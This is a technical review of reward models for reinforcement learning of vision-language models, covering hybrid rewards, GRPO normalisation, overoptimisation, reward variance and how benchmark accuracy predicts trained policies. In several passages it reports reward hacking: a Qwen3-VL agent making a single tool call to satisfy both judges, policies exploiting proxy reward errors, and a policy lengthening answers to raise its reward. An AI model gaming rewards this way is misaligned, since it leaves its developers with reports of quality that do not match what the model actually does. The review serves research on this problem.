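LLaVA-Wild and WildVision also use a language model to grade the responses. Part of the gain on these benchmarks could come from features that both the grader and BaseReward score highly, such as length. The results don't include response lengths, which would have been an easy check.

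V\* is both a source of training prompts and a test, and the paper doesn't mention how the researchers kept the two apart. The V\* project released separate training data, which they probably used. The scores also give little sign that test questions leaked into training. A policy rewarded for exact matches on those questions should have improved on them, but the exact-match policy scored 74.8, compared with 74.9 before training.

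A further limitation is that the policy is small and belongs to the same Qwen2.5-VL family as the backbones of both reward models. This doesn't obviously favour one reward model over the other, but the gains might differ for a larger policy or one from another family. The researchers also left out the two-model ensemble, so it is unclear whether its extra one or two points of accuracy would improve a policy.

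### Fifty-six comparisons or eight scores

R1-Reward only judges pairs, so to get a reward for each response, Zhang and colleagues had it compare every response with each of the other seven, in both orders. This takes 8 × 7 = 56 written judgements per prompt, whereas BaseReward produces eight scores without generating any text. If the batch size of 256 refers to prompts, each batch needs 14,336 written judgements from R1-Reward or 2,048 scores from BaseReward. The paper reports that waiting for rewards took up a substantial part of the training time with R1-Reward, but it doesn't say how many hours.

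Judging each pair twice doubles the work, but it is useful because R1-Reward's verdicts are sensitive to the order of the responses.

Adding up comparisons also discards how much better one response is than another. Suppose seven of the eight responses are equally good and the eighth is terrible. A scalar model might give the seven 2.0 each and the eighth −5.0, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. A pairwise judge that must always pick a winner, and does so consistently, ranks the eight responses and gives them 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. The bad response then gets an advantage of −1.53, and a good response that happened to come seventh gets −1.09.

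R1-Reward's weaker result may therefore be partly due to how the researchers turned its verdicts into rewards. The experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't separate the quality of the judgements from the method of adding them up.

### A wrong answer that earns 0.95

The hybrid reward for a response *y* is:

reward(*y*) = 1 if *y* matches the known answer, otherwise sigmoid(BaseReward(*y*))

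Suppose the question about the kitchen photo is "How many oranges are in the bowl?" and the answer is 5. One response is correct. A second includes a careful explanation of the count but gives 6, and BaseReward scores it 3.0. Two other wrong responses score 0.0 and −3.0. The sigmoid of 3.0 is 0.95, so the carefully explained wrong answer gets almost as much reward as the correct one.

The next table shows the GRPO advantages for these four responses under exact match and under the hybrid. The last two columns repeat the hybrid calculation after subtracting 5 from all of BaseReward's scores, or adding 5 to them:

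| Response | BaseReward score | Exact match | Hybrid | Hybrid, scores − 5 | Hybrid, scores + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | not used | +1.73 | +0.97 | +1.72 | +0.62 |
| Wrong but careful | 3.0 | −0.58 | +0.85 | −0.39 | +0.62 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −0.58 | −0.32 | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Wrong and poor | −3.0 | −0.58 | −1.49 | −0.67 | −1.73 |

With the original scores, training makes the careful wrong answer more likely, nearly as strongly as the correct one. If 5 is subtracted from the scores, training makes the careful wrong answer less likely. If 5 is added, training makes the mediocre wrong answer more likely as well. The Bradley-Terry loss and the pairwise accuracy are the same in all three cases, and nothing in BaseReward's training determines which case a given prompt will resemble.

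When BaseReward is the only reward, GRPO cancels any constant added to its scores. In the hybrid reward, the constant passes through the sigmoid and changes how those scores compare with the fixed reward of 1.

The scale of the scores also matters. The published examples from Skywork-VL Reward, the scalar model that Wang and colleagues built, range from −15.5 to 7.53. A sigmoid turns nearly all scores of that size into values very close to 0 or 1, so a hybrid reward using such a model would give many wrong answers either almost no credit or nearly full credit.

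The hybrid still gave the best results in practice. This may be because it ranks the responses even when all eight fail the exact match, whereas a pure rule gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The hybrid can also reward correct answers that the rule rejects, such as "five" instead of "5", and for those a reward of 0.95 is appropriate. The paper doesn't report how BaseReward scored the wrong answers during training, so careful wrong answers with high scores may have been rare.

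The same reasoning applies to zero-centring and length normalisation, which Zhang and colleagues rejected because neither improved benchmark accuracy. Zero-centring is meant to fix the level of the scores, which accuracy can't measure. In a hybrid reward, it would put a middling wrong answer near 0.5, which may be better or worse than where BaseReward put it. Length normalisation would also change the hybrid reward. For a careful wrong answer of 19 tokens, it would lower the score from 3.0 to 1.0 and the reward from 0.95 to 0.73. The paper has no training runs with and without each correction, which are the only way to settle whether they help.

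A simpler remedy is to score a reference response to the same prompt and subtract its score before applying the sigmoid:

reward for a wrong answer = sigmoid(BaseReward(*y*) − BaseReward(reference))

Subtracting the reference response's score cancels any constant added to all the scores. If the reference is a well-written correct response that scores 4.0, the careful wrong answer, which scores 3.0, gets a reward of sigmoid(3.0 − 4.0), or 0.27, and adding 5 to both scores doesn't change that. This requires one extra score per prompt, and it doesn't help when the reward model scores the wrong answer higher than the reference. Zhang and colleagues didn't try it, but several developers use a similar comparison with a reference.

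### Training with other reward models

Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to create preference pairs, and then trained a reasoning model on those pairs with a method called Mixed Preference Optimization. They repeated this with two general-purpose models in the role of judge. Their paper also gives the three judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Policy's MathVista score |
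|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 73.5 |

Here the judges rank in the same order on VL-RewardBench as the policies they trained do on MathVista. But the best and worst judges are 25 points apart on VL-RewardBench, while their policies are only 2.3 points apart on MathVista. Almost half of the total gain came with a judge that scored below chance on VL-RewardBench, whose pairs were chosen to fool small models. Some of that gain may come from the training method itself, but the paper has no run with randomly labelled pairs to show how much.

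Skywork-VL Reward raised the MathVista score by 4.3 points, while BaseReward on its own lowered it by 0.9. The results are hard to compare because the policies and training methods differ. The policy trained with Skywork-VL Reward learned from pairs that the reward model had already labelled. BaseReward was used in GRPO, where the reward model has to score new responses as the policy generates them, so the policy has more opportunity to find the reward model's weaknesses.

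The GRPO runs in *You Only Judge Once* are a closer match to BaseReward's, because Yang, Ma and colleagues also tested their policies on WildVision. Their policies gained 5.6 points with joint scoring, the same as BaseReward's, but only 1.2 points with separate scoring, which BaseReward uses. The size of the gain therefore depends on more than the type of reward model.

*BaseReward* reports only benchmark scores for two other well-known reward models, IXC-2.5-Reward (scalar) and MM-RLHF-Reward (critic-based). Training the same policy with IXC-2.5-Reward would have been particularly useful because it takes little compute to run and scores 16 points below BaseReward on VL-RewardBench. The comparison would have shown whether a large gap on that benchmark matters for training.

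### What developers use

Developers of vision-language models train at a much larger scale and describe their chosen rewards in technical reports. They seldom report results for alternatives, so the reports are better evidence that a reward is workable than that it is the best choice.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, gives the most detail. A program verifies responses to prompts with checkable answers, and a generative reward model scores responses to all other prompts. The reward model compares the policy's response with a reference, which is either a known good answer or the best of several responses from an earlier version of the policy. The reward comes from the probability of the model's one-token verdict. The model compares each pair in both orders to cancel out any position bias.

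This design avoids both problems described above. The reward has a clear meaning, because 0.8 is roughly an 80% chance of beating the reference. A wrong answer to a checkable question never gets a reward-model score, so it can't compete with a correct one. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, "hybrid" means mixing two kinds of prompt in each batch, whereas Zhang and colleagues mix two kinds of reward within one prompt.

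Seed1.5-VL's reward model also takes little compute to run. The policy writes only one response to each open-ended prompt, so the reward model runs twice and writes one token each time, whereas R1-Reward writes 56 judgements in GRPO. GRPO can't learn from a single response, so ByteDance used a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization. Training the reward model took 24,000 GPU hours, and the reinforcement learning took 60,000.

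Several smaller choices in the same report seem worth copying:

- The developers dropped prompts where the best of several responses scored barely higher than the average. On such prompts the reward model can't tell good responses from bad ones, and its noise would drive the training.
- They applied a small penalty for drifting from the original policy on open-ended prompts, to limit reward hacking, and none on checkable prompts.
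- They removed science and maths questions that a model could answer without the image or from a caption, because a check of the final answer would reward guessing from the text.

The reward model scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The developers wanted to let the policy explore different ways of thinking, but as a result nothing penalises faulty reasoning that leads to a good answer.

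ByteDance states in the report that this type of reward model is more robust than a Bradley-Terry one, but gives no figures. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two types on equal terms, each was ahead on one benchmark. This only weakly supports ByteDance's claim, although the comparison didn't include a reference answer, which may be the most valuable part of ByteDance's design.

Other developers also divide prompts by type. In the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), a router sends each response to the reward function for its task, and the reward models run as separate services so that training doesn't have to wait for them. GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses different rewards for different kinds of data, according to Zhang and colleagues. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes three levels. Rules check the format, a prompted vision-language model compares responses with a known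 answer where rules are too rigid, and a trained reward model scores responses only on tasks that have no known answer.

Alibaba's Qwen team seems to have moved away from scalar reward models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a text model, lists three sources of reward, namely rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a scalar model trained on human preferences. Six months later, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists only the first two for its general reinforcement learning stage. The judge is a large general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3, which scores each response against a reference on several criteria. The report doesn't explain the change. A judge of that size takes far more compute to run than a seven-billion-parameter scalar model.

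Reward hacking can happen even with a large judge. Qwen3-VL's developers also trained a model to use image tools over several steps, with one judge checking the final answer and another checking the reasoning. The model learned to make a single tool call regardless of the task, which was enough to satisfy both judges. The developers added a third reward that compares the number of tool calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

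By 2026, comparison with a reference had spread further. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning and compares each response with one from a stronger teacher model. Training with this reward model ran for 300 iterations, each with 512 prompts and eight responses per prompt, which required about 1.2 million comparisons. Comparing all the responses to each prompt with one another in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues did with R1-Reward, would have required 8.6 million.

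StepFun added penalties for specific failures that a preference score might miss. A response with a fabricated reference or link gets a reward of zero, and unjustified certainty and answers in the wrong language are also penalised. For questions with known answers, StepFun replaced exact matching with a 120-billion-parameter text model, which accepts equivalent answers in a different form. Unlike ByteDance's system, it also penalises correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning.

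StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of such a choice, though on text. Verifying science and maths answers with a model instead of a rule-based checker improved results by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps, a modest gain for a check that needs much more compute. The report also describes an additional verifier that lowers the reward model's training reward when the model picks the right response for a bad reason, much like the consistency check in R1-Reward.

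This table summarises the systems for vision-language models:

| System | Prompts with a known answer | Open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL (May 2025) | Program checks the answer | Generative reward model compares with a reference |
| MiMo-VL (June 2025) | Reward function chosen by task | Separate reward models for text and images |
| Keye-VL 1.5 (September 2025) | Prompted model compares with the answer | Trained reward model, no reference |
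| Qwen3-VL (November 2025) | Rules, or a large judge with a reference | Large judge with a reference |
| STEP3-VL-10B (January 2026) | Geometric measures, or a large text model as verifier | Generative reward model compares with a teacher's response, plus penalties |

These developers agree with Zhang and colleagues that responses should be checked directly against a known answer wherever possible. Their preference for a generative reward model with a reference is newer. It weakens one argument for scalar models, because with a fixed reference the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of responses. A scalar model still takes less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that it can train a small policy well.

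Most of these systems give one reward for the whole response. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that checks each statement about the image separately, so in the kitchen example it could penalise the statement about the newspaper without penalising the one about the oranges. A single score is even cruder for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because one task can involve many separate actions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a successor to MiMo-VL, applies reinforcement learning to such tasks and adds a separate module of penalties to refine the reward.

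## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse model?

R1-Reward was almost ten points more accurate than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench, yet BaseReward mostly trained the better policy. Mismatches like this are common with text models, and researchers have worked out the general reasons almost entirely by studying those models.

### Overoptimisation

The oldest explanation is that a policy eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked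 the gold score as the measure of true quality.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

Best-of-N: gold gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how much the proxy's errors lower the score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, Best-of-N would do best at *d* = 2, or about 148 samples, and the gain would be gone by *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues devised the Best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

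Larger proxy reward models and more training pairs gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the proxies learned almost nothing. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance from the original, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

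Newer reward models show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares a reasoning reward model trained for judging with an off-the-shelf one, both with four billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 802.8 with the judging-trained model and 542.3 with the off-the-shelf one. The first policy still led at step 450, by 577.1 to 414.3, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501.5, below the second. The ranking of the two reward models therefore depends on when training stops.

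Reward errors don't always do this much damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) graded responses against detailed rubrics for medical, legal and financial tasks, and found that training was robust to erroneous rewards.

The type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. It would rank 75% of pairs correctly, and on average half of any rise in its score would be a real improvement. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise like this slows progress but never makes true quality fall. A fall requires a more extreme kind of noise or a systematic flaw, such as giving higher scores for extra detail, which a policy can keep adding. Two reward models could therefore both be 75% accurate, but only the one with the systematic flaw would eventually make the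 policy worse.

### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A policy can also learn very slowly from an accurate reward model. Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks responses in the right order. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also depend on how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write for a prompt, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance.

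Suppose the policy gives three responses to the kitchen photo with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Accurate but flat | Less accurate but spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs and a bowl of oranges. | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Mugs and some fruit. | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| A relaxed breakfast for two, with […] a folded newspaper. | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

The flat reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. The other one gets the last two responses the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 67%. The simplest policy-gradient method gives each response an adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. At each step the logit changes by:

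change = learning rate × probability × (reward − average reward)

With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the best response's logit by 0.003 under the flat reward and by 0.2 under the less accurate, spread-out reward. The policy's average true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.501 with the flat reward and to 0.547 with the spread-out one. The flat reward would need about 43 steps to reach 0.547. Accuracy still helps, since accurate scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 would raise the average to 0.555 in one step.

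Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *V* be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount, measured by either the reward model or true quality, is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The proof covers ordinary language models, but it assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The bound also depends on factors such as the network, the maximum response length and the penalty for drifting. Because it is only a minimum, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

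For a simpler policy with a separate logit for every response, they prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. They also show that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses but nearly the same reward to all of another's.

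Multiplying the flat scores by 50 would solve the problem in the kitchen example. But with real models, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a few samples, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary tests and saw the same trends. A reward model's scores may also vary mostly across responses that the policy never generates, such as gibberish, and differ little among the ones it does.

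Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a text model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true quality. They trained five proxies on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but shrank the differences. These are three of the proxies and the two versions of ArmoRM:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
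|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The flattened copy raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, but true quality levelled off sooner with the proxies and could start to fall.

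After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because it comes from only six reward models, including a perfectly accurate one whose reward variance the researchers had deliberately lowered. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

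High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own score for every policy, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed between policies.

Best-of-N avoids the problem of flat scores because it depends only on which response scores highest. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

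### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes

Razin and colleagues ran the flattening experiment with RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When scores are noise-free, that division removes the disadvantage of a flat reward. If GRPO samples each kitchen response once, the flat scores become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, just as scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 would. The less accurate scores become +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. One step with the same learning rate now raises average true quality to 0.632 with the flat but more accurate reward and to 0.615 with the less accurate one.

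Real scores contain noise. Suppose irrelevant differences in wording shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The flat reward model would then prefer the newspaper response to the best one about 24% of the time, and GRPO would turn that mistake into a full-sized advantage. The spread-out reward model, which scores those two responses 0.8 apart, would almost never make that mistake.

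*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also concludes that, for scalar reward models in general, dividing by the standard deviation helps when the differences between scores are reliable and hurts when the scores are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiments with such noisy, clustered scores, dropping the division improved the results. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

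There is also a case for keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, it acts as a step size that adapts to how much each question's rewards vary. But it doesn't give every question equal influence. For rewards of +1 and −1, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible update still grows with the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 if four responses are correct and to 5.3 if only one is. With right-or-wrong rewards, low variance means that nearly all the responses are correct or nearly all are wrong, whereas with a scalar reward model it can simply mean that the scores are close together.

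In GRPO, the raw variance of a scalar reward model's scores probably matters less than how large the real differences between responses are relative to the noise.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training instead:

- **Harmful:** A bad response scores higher than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A middling score can also do harm if the policy writes the bad response often, because training may stall there.
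- **Harmless:** A response gets the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average, so training makes the response less likely anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are harmless too.
- **Helpful:** A mediocre response scores too low, which keeps the policy from settling for it.

In the last case, surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help the policy learn the best response. Suppose the policy writes the best kitchen response 1% of the time, the vague "Mugs and some fruit" 30% of the time and wrong responses otherwise. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, which average −0.44. By the update rule above, the vague response's logit rises by 0.37 in the first step and the best response's by only 0.014, because the policy writes the vague one much more often. Soon the policy writes almost nothing else and rarely samples the best response, whose reward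 is 0.2 higher. If the reward model wrongly gives the vague response −1, the vague response's logit falls slightly in the first step and the best response's rises by 0.020.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses with no features in common. When the good and mediocre responses are similar, learning one also helps the policy learn the other, and it may not get stuck. "Mugs and some fruit" is similar to the best response, so the real effect could be much weaker than in the example.

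They also tested the idea by training a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on prompts that each had two constraints. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions in which half credit did better, so this isn't a general argument against partial credit.

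### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each served in turn as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each one and compared the gain with what the true standard itself would have achieved:

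share of the gain = (true score after proxy training − starting score) / (true score after gold training − starting score)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement learning method. But reward models with similar accuracy trained policies of different quality, and for maths prompts under PPO, the correlation was only about 0.15. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the overall PPO correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Random label flips are a fairly mild flaw, so accuracy may predict less when reward models have systematic biases.

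Frick and colleagues used human judgements instead of a gold model. For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they had nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred one and a lower-ranked response became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without sampling new responses during training. The nine resulting policies and the comparison models collected 12,190 votes in total on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models.

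The best policy was rated 1216, against 1178 for the model before training, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model rated 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version from the same series.

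Accuracy on pairs labelled by Arena users was the best predictor of these ratings, and overall the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to a reward model's weakest categories raised the figure to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But the experiment used only the order of the scores to build the pairs, so it couldn't detect the problem of flat rewards. (DPO does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.)

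RewardBench 2 shows most clearly that the answer depends on how one uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on Best-of-N selection, having each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their Best-of-N results was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models in PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. This policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training and 60.3 after DPO on the same preference data. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies about as good as the DPO version. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, so the results don't show any later decline.

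Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy. For example, they dropped when the reward model was based on Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy was Tulu 3, even though both descend from the same Llama base model and use the same tokenizer. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results, though less. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise builders to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's line of models, rather than download the finished model.

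Later studies mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. They also tried a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did.

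*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models that all scored between 73% and 76% accuracy on one benchmark. Accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.37, while a measure that also considers the written reasoning correlated at 0.95. The first correlation is low partly because the accuracy range is so narrow. Accuracy will look more useful in any study that includes some very poor reward models, as the study of 113 reward models did.

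A reward model's size can affect how well it trains a policy, even when its measured accuracy barely changes. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one trained clearly better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a maths competition test was about 3% higher.

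### Inferences for multimodal reward models

None of these experiments trained a vision-language model, so their lessons for multimodal reward models are inferences. The most direct inference is that static benchmarks are more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for choosing among good ones. If a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made little difference in PPO, the one or two points that BaseReward gains from a second model may not improve a policy.

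Flat scores could be a particular problem with images. Eight responses to one photo may use nearly the same words and differ only in how many oranges they report. A reward model that relies mainly on wording would score them almost equally, and GRPO would then amplify the remaining noise. To check for this before training, a builder can sample eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts and compare the spread of each prompt's scores with how much a score changes when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. If the spread isn't clearly larger than that change, it makes sense to drop the prompt or try training without dividing by the spread. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends similar steps for image generators, based on its own analysis of GRPO.

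Because model lineage matters, someone training an InternVL policy should probably apply the BaseReward recipe to an InternVL backbone and compare the new reward model with the original BaseReward in a short training run, even if the original scores higher on benchmarks.

The hybrid reward gives partial credit, so a wrong answer can score up to 0.95. Shang and colleagues' results suggest that partial credit is riskiest when the policy writes plausible wrong answers far more often than correct ones. In that case, an exact-match reward may work better if at least some samples are correct. If almost none are, partial credit can get training started, and the builder can switch to exact match later.

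Since the reward curve won't show when true quality has peaked, the builder also needs to save checkpoints throughout the run and test them on questions with known answers or have human raters judge them.

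## Do multimodal benchmark scores predict which reward model selects better answers?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Best-of-N tests, which are much easier to run than reinforcement learning. Two benchmark papers ran such tests and found that benchmark scores predicted the results well. An October 2026 study found almost no relationship, and of the heads it compared, the one that selected captions best had the lowest VL-RewardBench score.

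### Strong correlations for general-purpose judges

Li, Wei and colleagues compared VL-RewardBench scores with Best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard image-based questions from many academic subjects. Two small policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question. Six general-purpose models then judged the answers in pairs to choose one. The correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement from using its choices on MMMU-Pro was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's. GPT-4o was the strongest judge and raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

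Hu and colleagues ran a broader test for Multimodal RewardBench 2. They paired each of the benchmark's four tasks with a separate test: GenAI-Bench for generating images, GEdit-Bench for editing them, ISG-Bench for answers that mix text and images, and EMMA for reasoning. For each task, a strong and a weaker policy produced eight responses per prompt, and each of seven judges picked a winner by knockout, which takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The correlation between the judges' benchmark scores and the scores of the responses they picked was above 0.8 for every task and policy. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA rose from 32% to 45%, and the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%.

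Six or seven judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.58 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.946, and 0.12 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.8 among seven judges. The pattern recurred across several tasks and policies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the repeats involve the same few judges.

The judges also varied widely in quality. The 16 models that Li, Wei and colleagues evaluated scored between 28.2% and 67.2% on VL-RewardBench, and the 15 in Hu and colleagues' main comparison averaged between 50.7% and 76.3%.

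A general-purpose judge can often answer a question itself and then look for a response that agrees. A model that is good at MMMU-Pro would then do well at both judging pairs and picking answers, so the benchmark score may partly measure general ability. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs even use MMMU-Pro questions, which links the two results more closely. Hu and colleagues took more care to avoid overlap. They removed the ISG-Bench pairs from the benchmark score before computing that correlation, and they left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because researchers often use those models to grade such tests.

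General ability isn't enough to make a model good at selecting answers, though. *ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose among up to 16 of GPT-4o's answers on five tests, including MMMU-Pro. The models scored each reasoning step from 1 to 5 instead of comparing answers. GPT-4o was the best of the seven at answering questions but a poor selector, possibly because it scored too generously. It had been the best judge in the VL-RewardBench test, where it compared other models' answers in pairs. A correlation measured with one judging method may therefore not hold for another.

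### A linear head on a frozen backbone

The contrary evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose reward models are much simpler than those judges. They froze a Qwen3-VL backbone and trained only a linear reward head, which has 2,048 adjustable numbers on the two-billion-parameter backbone. The head averages the internal state *h* over the tokens of the response, at a layer below the top, and takes a weighted sum:

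*r* = **w** · mean(*h*)

Each training pair consists of a human-written caption and an altered version of it. Half the alterations change a single word, such as a colour or a number. The others change several such words, reorder and drop sentences, attach the end of another image's caption, or replace the caption with one from another image. The loss is Bradley-Terry, except that it compares each real caption with all eight alternatives in a small batch.

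With so few adjustable numbers, the researchers could work out mathematically what the training pairs teach. If training includes a simple penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

**w** = (β/λ) × average of [P(wrong) × (*h*_real − *h*_altered)]

Here β is a fixed scale, the two *h* terms are averaged internal states, and P(wrong) is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The weights are thus an average of the differences between real and altered captions, with more influence for pairs the head finds hard. Different alterations generally produce different weights. (The optimiser that Li and colleagues used doesn't solve exactly this problem, so the formula is a guide to the trained heads and not a full description.)

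### Two heads with nearly the same score

To test whether a benchmark would detect such a difference, Li and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of the pairs where the alteration lowered CLIP's score most, and another on the quarter where it affected the score least. Each head was trained on 15,000 pairs and used the two-billion-parameter backbone.

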